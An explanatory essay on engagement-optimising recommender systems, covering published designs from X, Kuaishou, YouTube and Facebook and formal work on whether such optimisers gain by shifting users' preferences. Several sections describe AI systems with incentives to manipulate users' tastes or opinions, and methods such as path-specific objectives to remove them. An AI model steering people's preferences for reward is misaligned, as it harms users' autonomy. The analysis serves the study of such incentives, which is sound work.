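# Engagement-optimising recommender systems: what they can choose, their side effects, and what follows for agency

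## Recommenders, engagement and the two meanings of agency

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a platform. In an essay on bringing such systems closer to what users want, Vendrov and Nixon give the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. They treat search engines and shopping sites as borderline cases, because people come to those with a more explicit purpose. They report that users spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and that YouTube claimed more than a billion a day in 2019, though recommendations did not account for all of that time.

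Platforms generally tune their recommenders to raise engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Much of engagement's appeal is that it is easy to log and improve. Critics blame this practice for side effects, which are consequences of optimising engagement that the objective does not measure, from lost sleep to political extremism. These side effects are puzzling because a recommender cannot write a post or argue with anybody. For the most part, it can only select and order what other people have already made.

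### One evening's session

Suppose Ana opens a video app. The platform has a record of which videos it showed her on earlier visits, which she chose and how long she watched each one. The recommender uses that record to compute a slate, the ordered list of items she sees at one time. She skips the top two videos, watches nine minutes of a twelve-minute cookery lesson and returns to a new slate. The app records her response. When the platform next retrains its model, it includes Ana's response in the data along with those of other users, and the retrained model orders the slates from then on.

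Researchers often describe this loop in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its choices. In the standard textbook definition, which Chan, Salganik and colleagues quote in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), a learner selects actions and an environment responds with new situations and numerical rewards. In Ana's session, each slate is an action, and the reward is a number the platform computes from her response, such as minutes watched. The policy is the rule, usually learned, that maps what the system knows about her to the next slate.

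"State" can mean either the system's record of Ana or her own internal state. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represent Ana's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and each video as a list of the same length, x. The value she gets from engaging with a video is the dot product u_t · x, which is large when the video is strong in what she likes. Her preferences are part of a wider internal state, z_t, which includes everything else that affects her later behaviour. This state changes a little after every slate, but the policy has no access to it and chooses slates using only the history of past slates and choices.

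The action space is the set of outputs the system can choose from. A catalogue of only a thousand videos allows nearly 10³⁰ ordered slates of ten, and real catalogues are far larger. But every slate is a list of existing videos.

A recommender's horizon is how far into the future its training counts rewards. Designers train a myopic recommender only to raise the response to the item or slate now on the screen. To lengthen the horizon, they train the system to maximise a sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. When γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the system is myopic.

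An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose Ana's taste for cookery is 0.6 and her taste for politics is 0.5, but one political video would raise the latter to 0.9 for the rest of the evening. A myopic recommender shows her cookery, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and collects 1.8 over three videos. A recommender that counts all three rewards in full shows her politics and collects 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3. Politics becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.26, so the recommender need not look very far ahead. Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders have traditionally been myopic, but that optimising long-term engagement, typically by reinforcement learning, is a growing trend.

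### Russell's claim

The best-known argument that engagement optimisers reshape their users comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considered an algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the system presents. Russell wrote that "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to learn what people like and show them that. If the system can predict what people will click on, it can show them exactly that, and the platform earns more. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks, so maximising click-through would favour pushing users towards the extremes. He believed this was already happening and doing grave harm to democracy.

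His later statements differ a little. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* ties the manipulation to the algorithms' "long-term objective", which the passage on click-through left out, and suggests only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) raises the general worry that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy, much as culture and propaganda have long done for the powerful. Not everyone accepted the original version. A blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), called it bold and surprising, and the objections to it are substantial.

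### Three claims in one

Russell's argument is hard to assess partly because it conflates three claims. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that engagement differs from what users value on reflection, a difference called the proxy gap. Vendrov and Nixon assert that clicks and time spent correlate only weakly with what users care about. This can be true even if users never change. Ana may have watched an hour of celebrity gossip every night for years and regretted it every time. To establish the gap, a researcher needs a measure of value independent of clicks, such as Ana's answer the next morning when asked whether the hour was worth it. The researcher must then show that the two measures rank the same videos or feeds differently. Even that would not show harm. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their essay conceding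 that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was quite weak and speculative.

A separate claim is that what the recommender shows users like Ana changes what they want. This is called an induced preference shift. Carroll and colleagues assume that any policy will have some influence of this kind, but they noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice. Such influence is hard to measure. If two groups of users get different recommenders, their clicks will differ at once because they are choosing from different slates. A convincing test would assign users to recommenders at random and afterwards offer both groups the same menu. Even then, a viewer who is working through the old videos of a newly discovered channel may have gained information without changing her tastes. People's preferences also change for other reasons,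 so Carroll and colleagues propose a baseline: how preferences would have changed under a recommender that picked at random.

The strongest claim is that the system selects content *because* that content changes users. The change is part of why the policy scores well, which is called an incentive to shift preferences. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this with a causal diagram in which posts influence a user's opinion, and posts and opinion together influence clicks. The system can have an incentive to control the opinion only if a causal path runs from the posts through the opinion to the clicks, so removing either link removes the incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes a way to remove the second link by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that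 changing her opinion does not increase its reward.

However, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that a system with no incentive to influence users' preferences may still affect them systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. In the toy case, the myopic recommender might well make Ana keener on cookery without that effect playing any part in its choice.

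Retraining is where the two are easiest to confuse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the very behaviour they predict. Let φ be the model now in use, θ a candidate to replace it, and D(·) the data that people generate under a given model. The candidate's error once it is in use splits into two parts:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + (Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)))

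The term before the plus sign is the error on people as they currently behave, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the bracket "steering", and Russell's algorithm would be doing this. A platform that only retrains on its latest logs minimises the error on existing data and ignores the bracket. It can still reach a stable point, where the data fit the model because the model helped to produce them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A self-confirming loop between Ana and her feed would therefore be evidence that exposure matters, but very little evidence of an incentive.

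*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test, which is whether the system would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. For Ana, this means retraining the recommender in a setting where political videos don't change her tastes. Three political videos now bring 1.5 and three cookery videos still bring 1.8, so the long-horizon system goes back to cookery. This shows that its earlier choice of politics depended on the effect on her tastes. If it had stuck with politics, some other explanation would be needed. The test has to include the training process, because a policy that engineers have frozen after training will not adapt to anything.

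Reading the objective is therefore not enough to tell which incentives a system will act on. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present in a task, incentives that the learning algorithm can detect, and incentives that the trained system acts on. A myopic algorithm can hide an incentive. A long-horizon algorithm may expose it but still fail to exploit it, because how people will change is too hard to learn to predict or because other ways of getting clicks work better.

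### Whose agency?

"Agency" means different things when applied to recommenders and to their users. User agency is the degree to which users' own intentions determine what they see and how long they stay. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Liao and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American users about how much agency they felt they had, and found that autoplay and recommendations mostly undermined this feeling while search and playlists supported it. A recommender that changes users' preferences does not necessarily reduce their agency. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that users often consent to having their preferences changed. For example, someone may follow a film channel to acquire a taste for silent cinema.

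System agency is the degree to which a system selects its actions for their effects on the world. AI researchers' everyday use of "agent" is too loose to settle how much system agency a recommender has, since Russell's definition covers anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. According to Chan and colleagues, a system is more agentic the less its designers specify how to reach a goal, the more directly it acts without a human in between, the more it behaves as if built to achieve a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. They set aside consciousness and moral agency, and insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from the people who built it.

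More agency for the system does not always mean less for the user. An autoplay timer that starts the next video on a fixed list has almost no agency, yet it can keep Ana up past midnight. Vendrov and Nixon imagine the opposite case, a recommender that would let users say in plain language that they want to get fit or see more of their friends, and would then adjust its suggestions towards those goals. That system would plan further ahead than Ana's app does, and her intentions would count for more. Evidence about one kind of agency therefore cannot replace evidence about the other, so both need examining.

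### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can prove what follows from a set of assumptions, for instance that a given objective rewards changing users, but the proof doesn't establish whether those assumptions hold for any real feed.

In a simulation, researchers can let an algorithm interact with artificial users for as long as they like, without risk to real people. This is a good way to find out whether an algorithm would exploit changeable users, but a poor way to find out whether real people are changeable, because in most simulations the researchers wrote the rule by which the users change. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) adds that simulation studies of recommenders vary so much in approach, and report so little about their methods, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate.

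Randomised experiments on real users provide the strongest evidence of cause and effect. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 articles, describes weaknesses that matter here. People in the control group respond to what people in the treatment group do, which can bias the estimate. Platforms run such experiments routinely but restrict outsiders' access to the results. An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand people for a month is also too small and short to change how producers of content behave, although they do adapt to recommenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* mentions American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention.

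Audits record what a platform serves to bots that imitate users or to volunteers who follow instructions. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) classes both as observational studies, which are prone to selection bias and confounding. An audit can show where recommendations lead a given profile, but a bot has no preferences to shift, so a bot audit cannot by itself show that anyone's preferences changed.

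Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn what people value on reflection and whether they feel in charge of their viewing, which behavioural logs leave out. These methods are nearly indispensable for studying the proxy gap and user agency, but they provide almost no evidence about system agency. Ana can report that the app pulled her along, but she cannot tell whether it chose the videos to have that effect.

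## Published system descriptions: what a recommender can choose

Companies that run large recommenders sometimes publish engineering papers or code showing how the systems work. These documents are the best public evidence of what a recommender can choose, because an audit records only the slate that a system served and not the alternatives it passed over. But company engineers wrote most of them, usually to report an improvement to one component, so they contain much detail about that component and little about the rest of the system.

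### From the catalogue to the screen

A large platform cannot run its most accurate model on every item in the catalogue each time somebody opens the app. Engineers therefore build the recommender in stages, each passing fewer items to a slower, more accurate one. *SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Retrieval cuts a very large pool to thousands of candidates, ranking models score these and keep hundreds, and a re-ranking stage sets the order the user sees. Most of the *SWIM* team works at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose app has more than 400 million daily users.

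The code that X, formerly Twitter, has published for its For You feed is an unusually full example. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to release the code within a week and to publish it again every four weeks. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the release to 20 January. An update on 15 May added a pipeline that outsiders can run, with a small trained model. X (2026) describes the system's stages in the notes that accompany the code.

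Retrieval draws on recent posts from accounts Ana follows and on posts from everywhere else on the platform. To search the second group, the system uses one neural network to turn Ana's history into a list of numbers and another to turn each post into a list of numbers. It then fetches the posts whose lists have the largest dot products with Ana's. This is the same calculation as u · x, with an estimate in place of Ana's actual preferences.

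Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, Ana's own posts, posts behind a paywall she hasn't paid for, and anything from accounts she has blocked or containing words she has muted. They also remove posts she has already seen, so the feed can't persuade her by repeating the same post, though propagandists and advertisers rely heavily on repetition. The feed can repeat a theme, but only if enough people have posted about it.

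For each surviving post, a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a follow, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(action 1) + w₂ · P(action 2) + …

Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The notes give the signs of the weights but not their values, a serious omission because the values can decide the order of posts. Suppose the system predicts that Ana has a 20% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a provocative post, it predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. If a like is worth 1, a reply 10 and a report −100, the calm post scores 0.25 and the provocative one 0.20. If the weight on replies is doubled, the calm post scores 0.30 and the provocative one 0.40,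 so the order flips even though the predictions about Ana are the same.

The system finally sorts the posts by score, takes the top ones and runs another check for deleted posts, spam and violence. On this description the For You ranker is myopic, because the formula counts only Ana's likely response to the post itself, not what she does afterwards. The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so it cannot find combinations of posts that work well together. The main exception is a later adjustment that lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly.

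### One list out of seventy

Kuaishou's re-ranker does compare whole slates. One program, the generator, builds about 70 lists from 60 candidates. A second program, the evaluator, scores every list, and the app shows the winner. The evaluator computes

V = S₁r₁ + S₂r₂ + … + S_T r_T

where S_t is the probability that the user gets as far as position t in the list, and r_t is the expected reward there, for instance play time, if she does get that far. To obtain S_t, the evaluator multiplies together the estimated probabilities that she keeps scrolling after each earlier video.

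This makes order matter. Suppose Ana would watch video A for three minutes and then continue with probability 0.5, while she would watch video B for two minutes and continue with probability 0.9. Showing A first gives an expected watch time of 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.0 minutes. Showing B first gives 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 minutes, so the evaluator puts B first even though Ana would watch A for longer. It chooses the opening video partly for its effect on whether she continues, but it considers only effects within the list.

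Pu and colleagues use lists of six, and 60 candidates allow 60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁰, ordered lists of that length. The evaluator compares about 70 of them, roughly one in 500 million. With lists of ten, there would be about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ possible lists.

Recommenders are restricted mainly in the kind of output they can produce, so counting the possible lists gives a poor idea of the restriction. The recommender examines few options because computing time is limited, and faster hardware or a better generator would relax that limit. Even a system that compared all 36 billion lists would have to return a list of six existing videos. It could not tell Ana that her friends had stopped watching cookery, or answer her when she objected.

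The published systems also share several narrower restrictions. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large-scale use of reinforcement learning for retrieval at YouTube, with an action space on the order of millions of videos. The table compares that system with the two newer ones.

| Restriction | Example | What would loosen it |
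|---|---|---|
| Existing items only | X ranks posts that its users have already written | Software that makes items as well as choosing them |
| Eligibility filters | X drops seen posts, blocked accounts and muted words | New filter rules |
| One output channel | Kuaishou's re-ranker returns an ordered list | Control of notifications, messages or prices |
| Limited user data | YouTube's 2018 model used past videos, responses, and context such as device and time | More tracking, or asking users directly |
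| Short horizon | Kuaishou's score stops at the last video in the list | Credit for later lists or return visits |
| Closeness to logged behaviour | YouTube's 2018 policy learned from earlier recommenders' choices | More experimentation on live users |

Some of these restrictions are firmer than others. Engineers can rewrite a filter or add a data source without changing the basic system. The short horizon is a firmer restriction, even where a paper describes its aim as the value of a whole session. During training, Kuaishou's evaluator learns to predict the probability that a user will make the next request for videos. But when it picks a list, the user has already made the request, so the evaluator sets that probability to 1 and adds up rewards only within the list. A list therefore doesn't score higher for making the user more likely to request another.

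### Learning from another recommender's choices

The restriction to logged behaviour needs more explanation, because it bears directly on whether a recommender could discover that changing its users pays.

Reinforcement learning became famous through games, where a system can play millions of rounds against a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on the method's success. Recommenders generally have no such simulator. Chen and colleagues judged user behaviour too complex to simulate realistically, and the only way to learn how someone responds to a recommendation is to show it to a real person. They therefore trained mostly on logs from earlier recommenders, most of which they could not control.

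Those logs over-represent whatever the earlier recommenders tended to show. To correct for this, the team gave each logged choice the weight

π(a | s) / β(a | s)

where s is the model's estimate of the user's state, a is the video, π is the new policy's probability of choosing that video and β is the old recommenders' probability. If the new policy would show a video to users like Ana 20% of the time and the old ones did so 2% of the time, each such record counts ten times. If the old ones did so 0.01% of the time, each record counts 2,000 times, and one viewer's odd reaction can swing the training. The further the new policy moves from the old ones, the less reliable its estimates become. For a video that the old systems never showed in that situation, there are no records to reweight.

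The weight above is also a simplification. An exact correction would account for how often each policy brings users into state s, and would multiply by the corresponding ratio for every later choice. Chen and colleagues left those terms out because they make the estimates too noisy. As a result, training credits a video with the rewards that followed it under the old recommenders, even if the new policy would have shown different videos next.

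In Ana's case, three political videos in a row bring 2.3, and three cookery videos bring 1.8. Suppose the old recommender always returned to cookery after a political video. In its logs, the political video brings 0.5 and each of the two cookery videos after it brings 0.6, for a total of 1.7. Because this is less than 1.8, the new policy learns from the logs to open with cookery, even though three political videos would bring more.

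Repeated retraining could still find this sequence. If the logs contain a few cases where a second political video followed the first, the next policy can learn that political videos do well with users who have just watched one. Once that policy is live, its logs record higher totals after a political opening, and a later policy may learn to open with politics. Nobody has to plan the sequence, but the system has to keep showing some political openings in the meantime, and its estimate of Ana's state has to reflect the change in her.

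A later system, described in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), relaxes the simplification. It also trains without live users, learning only from sessions that another policy produced, but it multiplies the probability ratios across several steps. A rare run of three political videos can therefore count for more if the new policy would make that run common. Such a system could, in principle, find the plan in Ana's example sooner, provided the run appears in the logs often enough to outweigh the noise.

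### Facebook's notifications: two actions and a long horizon

Facebook's notification system has a far smaller action space. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the toolkit the company used to train it. Other software produces a candidate notification, such as one telling Ana that a friend has commented on her photograph, and the policy either sends it to her phone or drops it.

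The previous system predicted the probability that Ana would click, combined it with other predictions in a weighted score and filtered the candidates by that score. This misses the difference that the notification makes. Somebody who is about to open the app anyway may be very likely to click, yet sending her anything gains the platform almost nothing. The replacement estimates a quantity Q for each option: the discounted sum of future rewards if the system takes that option now. The rewards include interactions and activity on Facebook, less a penalty for each notification sent. The system sends when

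sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold

The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1. In an invented example, Ana will open the app tonight whether or not she gets a notification, so her Q(send) is 5.1 and her Q(drop) is 5.0. Ben has been away for a week, and his values are 1.5 and 0.5. Applying the sigmoid to the difference between each person's two values gives about 0.52 for Ana and 0.73 for Ben. With a threshold of 0.6, Ben gets a notification and Ana doesn't, even though she is more likely to click.

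This policy chooses whether to send or drop a notification based on the estimated effect of each action on what a person does next, whereas X's formula and Kuaishou's list score don't account for effects beyond the slate. It also reaches people who have put the phone down. The number of available actions is therefore evidently a bad measure of influence. Repeated choices between two actions also give the policy many options, since twenty notifications in a row can be sent or dropped in about a million patterns.

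Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions for certain types of notification, but give no figures. A related notification system for Facebook page managers was trained on several weeks of data to identify those whom notifications would help to stay active in the long term. Earlier models had raised these managers' activity but lowered click-through on the notifications. The new one raised daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity without lowering click-through.

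Facebook's engineers also found that the reliance on old logs fades after launch. In a live test, the new notification policy at first performed as well as the system it would replace, then did better as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. When such algorithms learn from a fixed batch of another policy's data, they tend to assign unrealistic values to actions they have never observed, and generating its own data lets a policy correct these errors.

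Before engineers apply reinforcement learning to a problem, a program in Facebook's toolkit checks whether any recorded feature of the user's state both depends on the system's actions and predicts the reward. If no feature does, planning ahead brings no benefit, and engineers can use a simpler method that estimates the immediate return of each action. The program thus looks for a path of the same shape as the one from posts through opinion to clicks in the diagram of Everitt and colleagues, and treats its absence as a fault in the problem. Engineers therefore choose long-horizon methods for problems in which influencing the user's recorded state can increase the reward. The features on that path may be harmless, such as how many notifications Ana has received today, so passing the check does not mean that the system influences anyone's preferences.

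The approach spread within the company. According to Meta AI's *Open-sourcing ReAgent, a modular, end-to-end platform for building reasoning systems*, Facebook used the successor to this toolkit to make tens of billions of decisions a day across all its uses, not only notifications.

### Generated identifiers and generated videos

YouTube's recommender now includes a language model. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes adapting a model from Google's Gemini family to the retrieval stage, where it generates recommendations token by token, as a chatbot generates a reply. Since language models can write anything, this might seem to remove the restriction to existing items.

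The tokens here are codes that identify videos, rather than words. Each video's identifier consists of several codes, which a separate model computes from the video's content, guided by data on which videos people watch together. The first code has 2,048 possible values, the second 1,024 and the third 512, so three codes allow about a billion combinations. Engineers add the codes to the language model's vocabulary and train the model on watch histories and video descriptions. They then fine-tune it to predict the identifiers of videos that users clicked on. When Ana opens the app, the model generates a set of likely identifiers, and the system looks up the matching videos in a catalogue of billions that people have uploaded. Fewer than 5% of the generated identifiers match no video.

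PLUM widens the choice in practice. He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of a model's impressions, meaning the times its recommendations appeared to users. PLUM's count was 2.6 times that of the older retrieval model for long videos and about 13 times for YouTube's short videos. This matters because a catalogue of billions offers little choice if the same small fraction fills most slates. PLUM can reach more of the catalogue, though the kind of thing it can output hasn't changed.

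After the middle stage of its training, the model can still write ordinary text, and the paper lists generating identifiers and language seamlessly together as a direction for future research. The final training task and the lookup restrict the model to the catalogue. Engineers could remove both without inventing a new type of model.

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated clips, and OpenAI launched an app with a similar feed, built around its Sora video model. In both, users typed the prompts, and the resulting clips joined a pool from which a recommender could choose. AI generation made it easier to add clips to the pool, but the recommender could still show only clips that already existed.

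A recommender is limited to its catalogue unless the feed's own software decides what to generate for a particular viewer and learns from her response. Ana, for example, likes cookery more than politics. A catalogue recommender can lead her from cookery to politics only if somebody has made the videos in between. A generator could produce a cookery lesson with one remark about farm subsidies, measure whether she kept watching, and make the next lesson slightly more political. It could also try fifty versions of the remark on fifty people like her. Arguments about recommenders that rely on the limits of the catalogue would not apply to such a system.

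### What people decide for the system

Company staff have already made many of the decisions that a recommender appears to make, most clearly the choice of objective. At X, staff set the sign and size of each weight in the objective. At YouTube, He and colleagues use a handcrafted reward to decide which logged clicks the model should learn from. Facebook's toolkit stores measures such as clicks and comments separately. At the start of training, an engineer enters the weights that combine them into a reward, so she can try a new reward without collecting new data.

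A product team also decides the setting in which the recommender operates, including whether the next video starts by itself, how many seconds Ana has to stop it, and whether autoplay is on by default. The team can make these choices without involving the ranking model, but they affect how long she stays and therefore what the model learns about her. With autoplay on, for example, the logs may record similar watch times for a viewer who fell asleep and one who was absorbed.

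In Facebook's notification system, the engineers set the penalty for sending. They also added an automatic controller that adjusted the threshold to keep the new policy's mix of sending and dropping close to the old policy's, so the learned policy could change who received notifications much more freely than how many went out.

Finally, people decide which version of a system to keep. Companies do this with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to the current version or a changed one and compare the results. Kuaishou tested its evaluator for seven days on 5% of traffic, judging it by time in the app and by a seven-day measure of whether users kept returning. Time in the app rose by 0.35% and the retention measure by 0.05%.

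Because of these tests, the company and its software together optimise over a longer horizon than the ranking model does. Kuaishou's evaluator adds up rewards over a single list, but its developers compared it with its predecessor over a week. Suppose a company tries a hundred myopic rankers and keeps whichever brings most people back after seven days. If one succeeds because it makes viewing more of a habit, the company will tend to keep it, even though no ranker planned that effect and no employee knows the reason. This is a slow and crude way to optimise, since each test only measures how a whole system performs, while training adjusts millions of parameters. Still, the overall process can select for long-term effects even when every model is myopic, which is one reason to ask whether the company and its software together form an agent.

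### Facebook's 2018 change and the supply of posts

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would reorder its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing of public posts. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company made the change largely by weighting types of interaction. A like was worth one point and a significant comment was worth thirty points, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in September 2021.

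The recommender still produced an ordered list of posts, but the posts began to change. The Journal reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. In reply to the coverage, Facebook argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

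That reply does not really answer the narrower claim about publishers, which is better supported. Even so, the documents are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because nobody observed the same publishers under the old weights. The documents record what company researchers, publishers and party staff believed was happening, and political posts could have become angrier in 2018 for many other reasons.

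A simple model shows why the effect is plausible. Suppose each creator chooses a post x to maximise

E(x) − c(x)

where E(x) is the number of views it will get, given the ranking rule and what everyone else posts, and c(x) is what it costs her to make, including any damage to her reputation. The situation settles when no creator can do better by changing her own post alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

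Suppose two publishers compete for one slot worth 1,000 views, and each can publish either the calm or the provocative post from the example of X's formula. When a reply is worth 10, the calm post scores higher, so both publishers post calmly and get 500 views each on average. When a reply is worth 20, the provocative post scores higher. Suppose also that provocation harms a publisher's reputation by the equivalent of 100 lost views. If only one publisher turns provocative, she takes the whole slot and ends up with 900. If both do, each ends up with 400, which is less than when both were calm. Neither will go back to calm posts alone, because she would then get no views.

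The ranker in this model is entirely myopic and contains no representation of publishers. The publishers adapt to the ranker, and they can plan as far ahead as they like. The model exaggerates how completely the supply would shift towards provocative content, because real readers get tired of it and real publishers know the ranking rule only roughly. It still fits BuzzFeed's complaint and the case of the American politicians who learned to be less civil.

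On any given evening, Ana's recommender can show her only what somebody has already posted. But over months, its weights influence what people post, so the catalogue comes to contain items that nobody would have made under a different ranking.

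## Theory: when an optimiser gains by changing its users

A recommender can gain by changing its user even if it has only two things to show. Suppose Ana's app offers two series, A and B, and the recommender chooses only which one supplies the next episode. At first, she watches each episode of A for 10 minutes and each episode of B for 8. Each time she sees B, she acquires a lasting taste for it with probability p, after which she watches every episode of B for 15 minutes. The recommender chooses T episodes in a row to maximise the total minutes she watches.

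If it always shows A, the total is 10T. If it shows B once and then shows whichever series she would watch for longer, the expected total is

8 + (T − 1)(10 + 5p)

because each later episode brings 15 minutes with probability p and 10 minutes otherwise. Opening with B is therefore better when

5p(T − 1) > 2

The 2 is the number of minutes the recommender gives up by opening with B, and the left-hand side is the expected gain in later episodes. With two episodes, p has to exceed 0.4. With ten, it only has to exceed about 0.044. In an endless series of episodes, a discount factor of γ = 0.5 gives the same threshold as two episodes, and γ = 0.9 gives the same threshold as ten. With a single episode the left-hand side is zero, so the recommender shows A however persuadable Ana is. The recommender can therefore have an incentive to change her even with a tiny action space, but only if its horizon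 is longer than one step.

The calculation favours the recommender because it assumes that the system can detect directly whether Ana's taste has changed. In practice, the system has to show her another episode of B and measure how long she watches. If she still stops after 8 minutes, it has lost another two minutes of viewing, though the second showing was also another chance to change her taste. With the best rule for when to stop showing B, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.57 for two episodes and from 0.044 to about 0.064 for ten.

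### Lengthening and shortening the horizon

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They consider a person whose preferences a particular action would irreversibly change, and a system that maximises the sum of her rewards, each judged by her preferences at that moment. They argue that a recommender trained on long-term engagement does roughly this. If her average reward after the change is higher than any average she could get without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy takes the action.

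The recommender may have to plan far ahead to gain from changing Ana. If B has one chance in a thousand of changing her, the recommender gains only when T exceeds 401 episodes, or about six weeks at ten episodes an evening. The theorem also assumes that the change is permanent. If Ana's new taste wore off after three episodes, the recommender would gain only if p exceeded about 0.13, however far ahead it planned.

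A horizon of one step is a weaker safeguard than it appears from the two series. In those, the video that changes Ana is also the one she watches less at first, so a myopic recommender has no reason to show it. Clickbait, an example from Carroll and colleagues, works the other way. It gets more engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less later. A myopic recommender always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues cite this as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

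Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence broadly. They count clickbait as one because every optimal myopic policy changes users compared with having no system. But users' disillusionment does not increase the recommender's reward, so it is a side effect.

The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If one action is a whole slate or an hour of autoplay, Ana's taste can change partway through and raise the reward for that action. So a system that is myopic across sessions can still gain by changing her taste within one.

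### Control incentives

Researchers can look for such incentives without knowing p or the viewing times. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the system's decision, its utility (the quantity it maximises) and everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. For the two series, arrows run from the opening episode to Ana's taste, from her taste to the total minutes, and from the opening episode directly to the total minutes.

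They then define an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the utility, X some other variable and X_d the value that X would take if the decision were d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d, given what the system knows when it decides. In other words, the system's expected score would change if X behaved as though the system had made a different decision, while the actual decision kept all its other effects.

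With two episodes and p = 0.5, the best policy opens with B and yields an expected 20.5 minutes. If B still opens but Ana has the taste she would have had after watching A, the total falls to 8 + 10 = 18. The two figures differ, so the recommender has a control incentive on her taste.

The incentive to control Ana's taste can exist even when the best policy leaves it unchanged. With p = 0.1, opening with A brings 20 minutes and opening with B brings 8 + 10.5 = 18.5, so the recommender opens with A. But if Ana could watch A and still have the taste that B would have given her, the expected total would be 20.5. Control over her taste would therefore be useful, but the only available method is to open with B, which loses 2 minutes at first and gains an expected 0.5 later.

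A control incentive on X requires a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that wherever there is such a chain, some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* corrected an earlier definition that also counted things a system would benefit from controlling but cannot affect, such as the opinions Ana held before she installed the app.

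*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the same chain to a formal definition of intention. Under this definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A recommender whose reward doesn't depend on Ana's taste therefore can't change her taste intentionally, though it may still do so unintentionally.

### Taking the change out of the score

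Farquhar and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by changing how the system scores its actions. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. Political opinions are an example, because few people would trust a platform's engineers to write down which ones Ana should have. Under a path-specific objective, the system scores each action by its effects on everything except the delicate part, and calculates those effects as if the delicate part developed the way it would under some default action.

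In a ten-episode example with A as the default and Ana's taste as the delicate part, the system now calculates as if her taste will stay the same whatever it shows. Opening with B then scores 8 + 90 = 98 and always showing A scores 100, so the system shows A for any value of p. If a friend gets Ana hooked on B, the next calculation starts from her new taste and the system shows her B.

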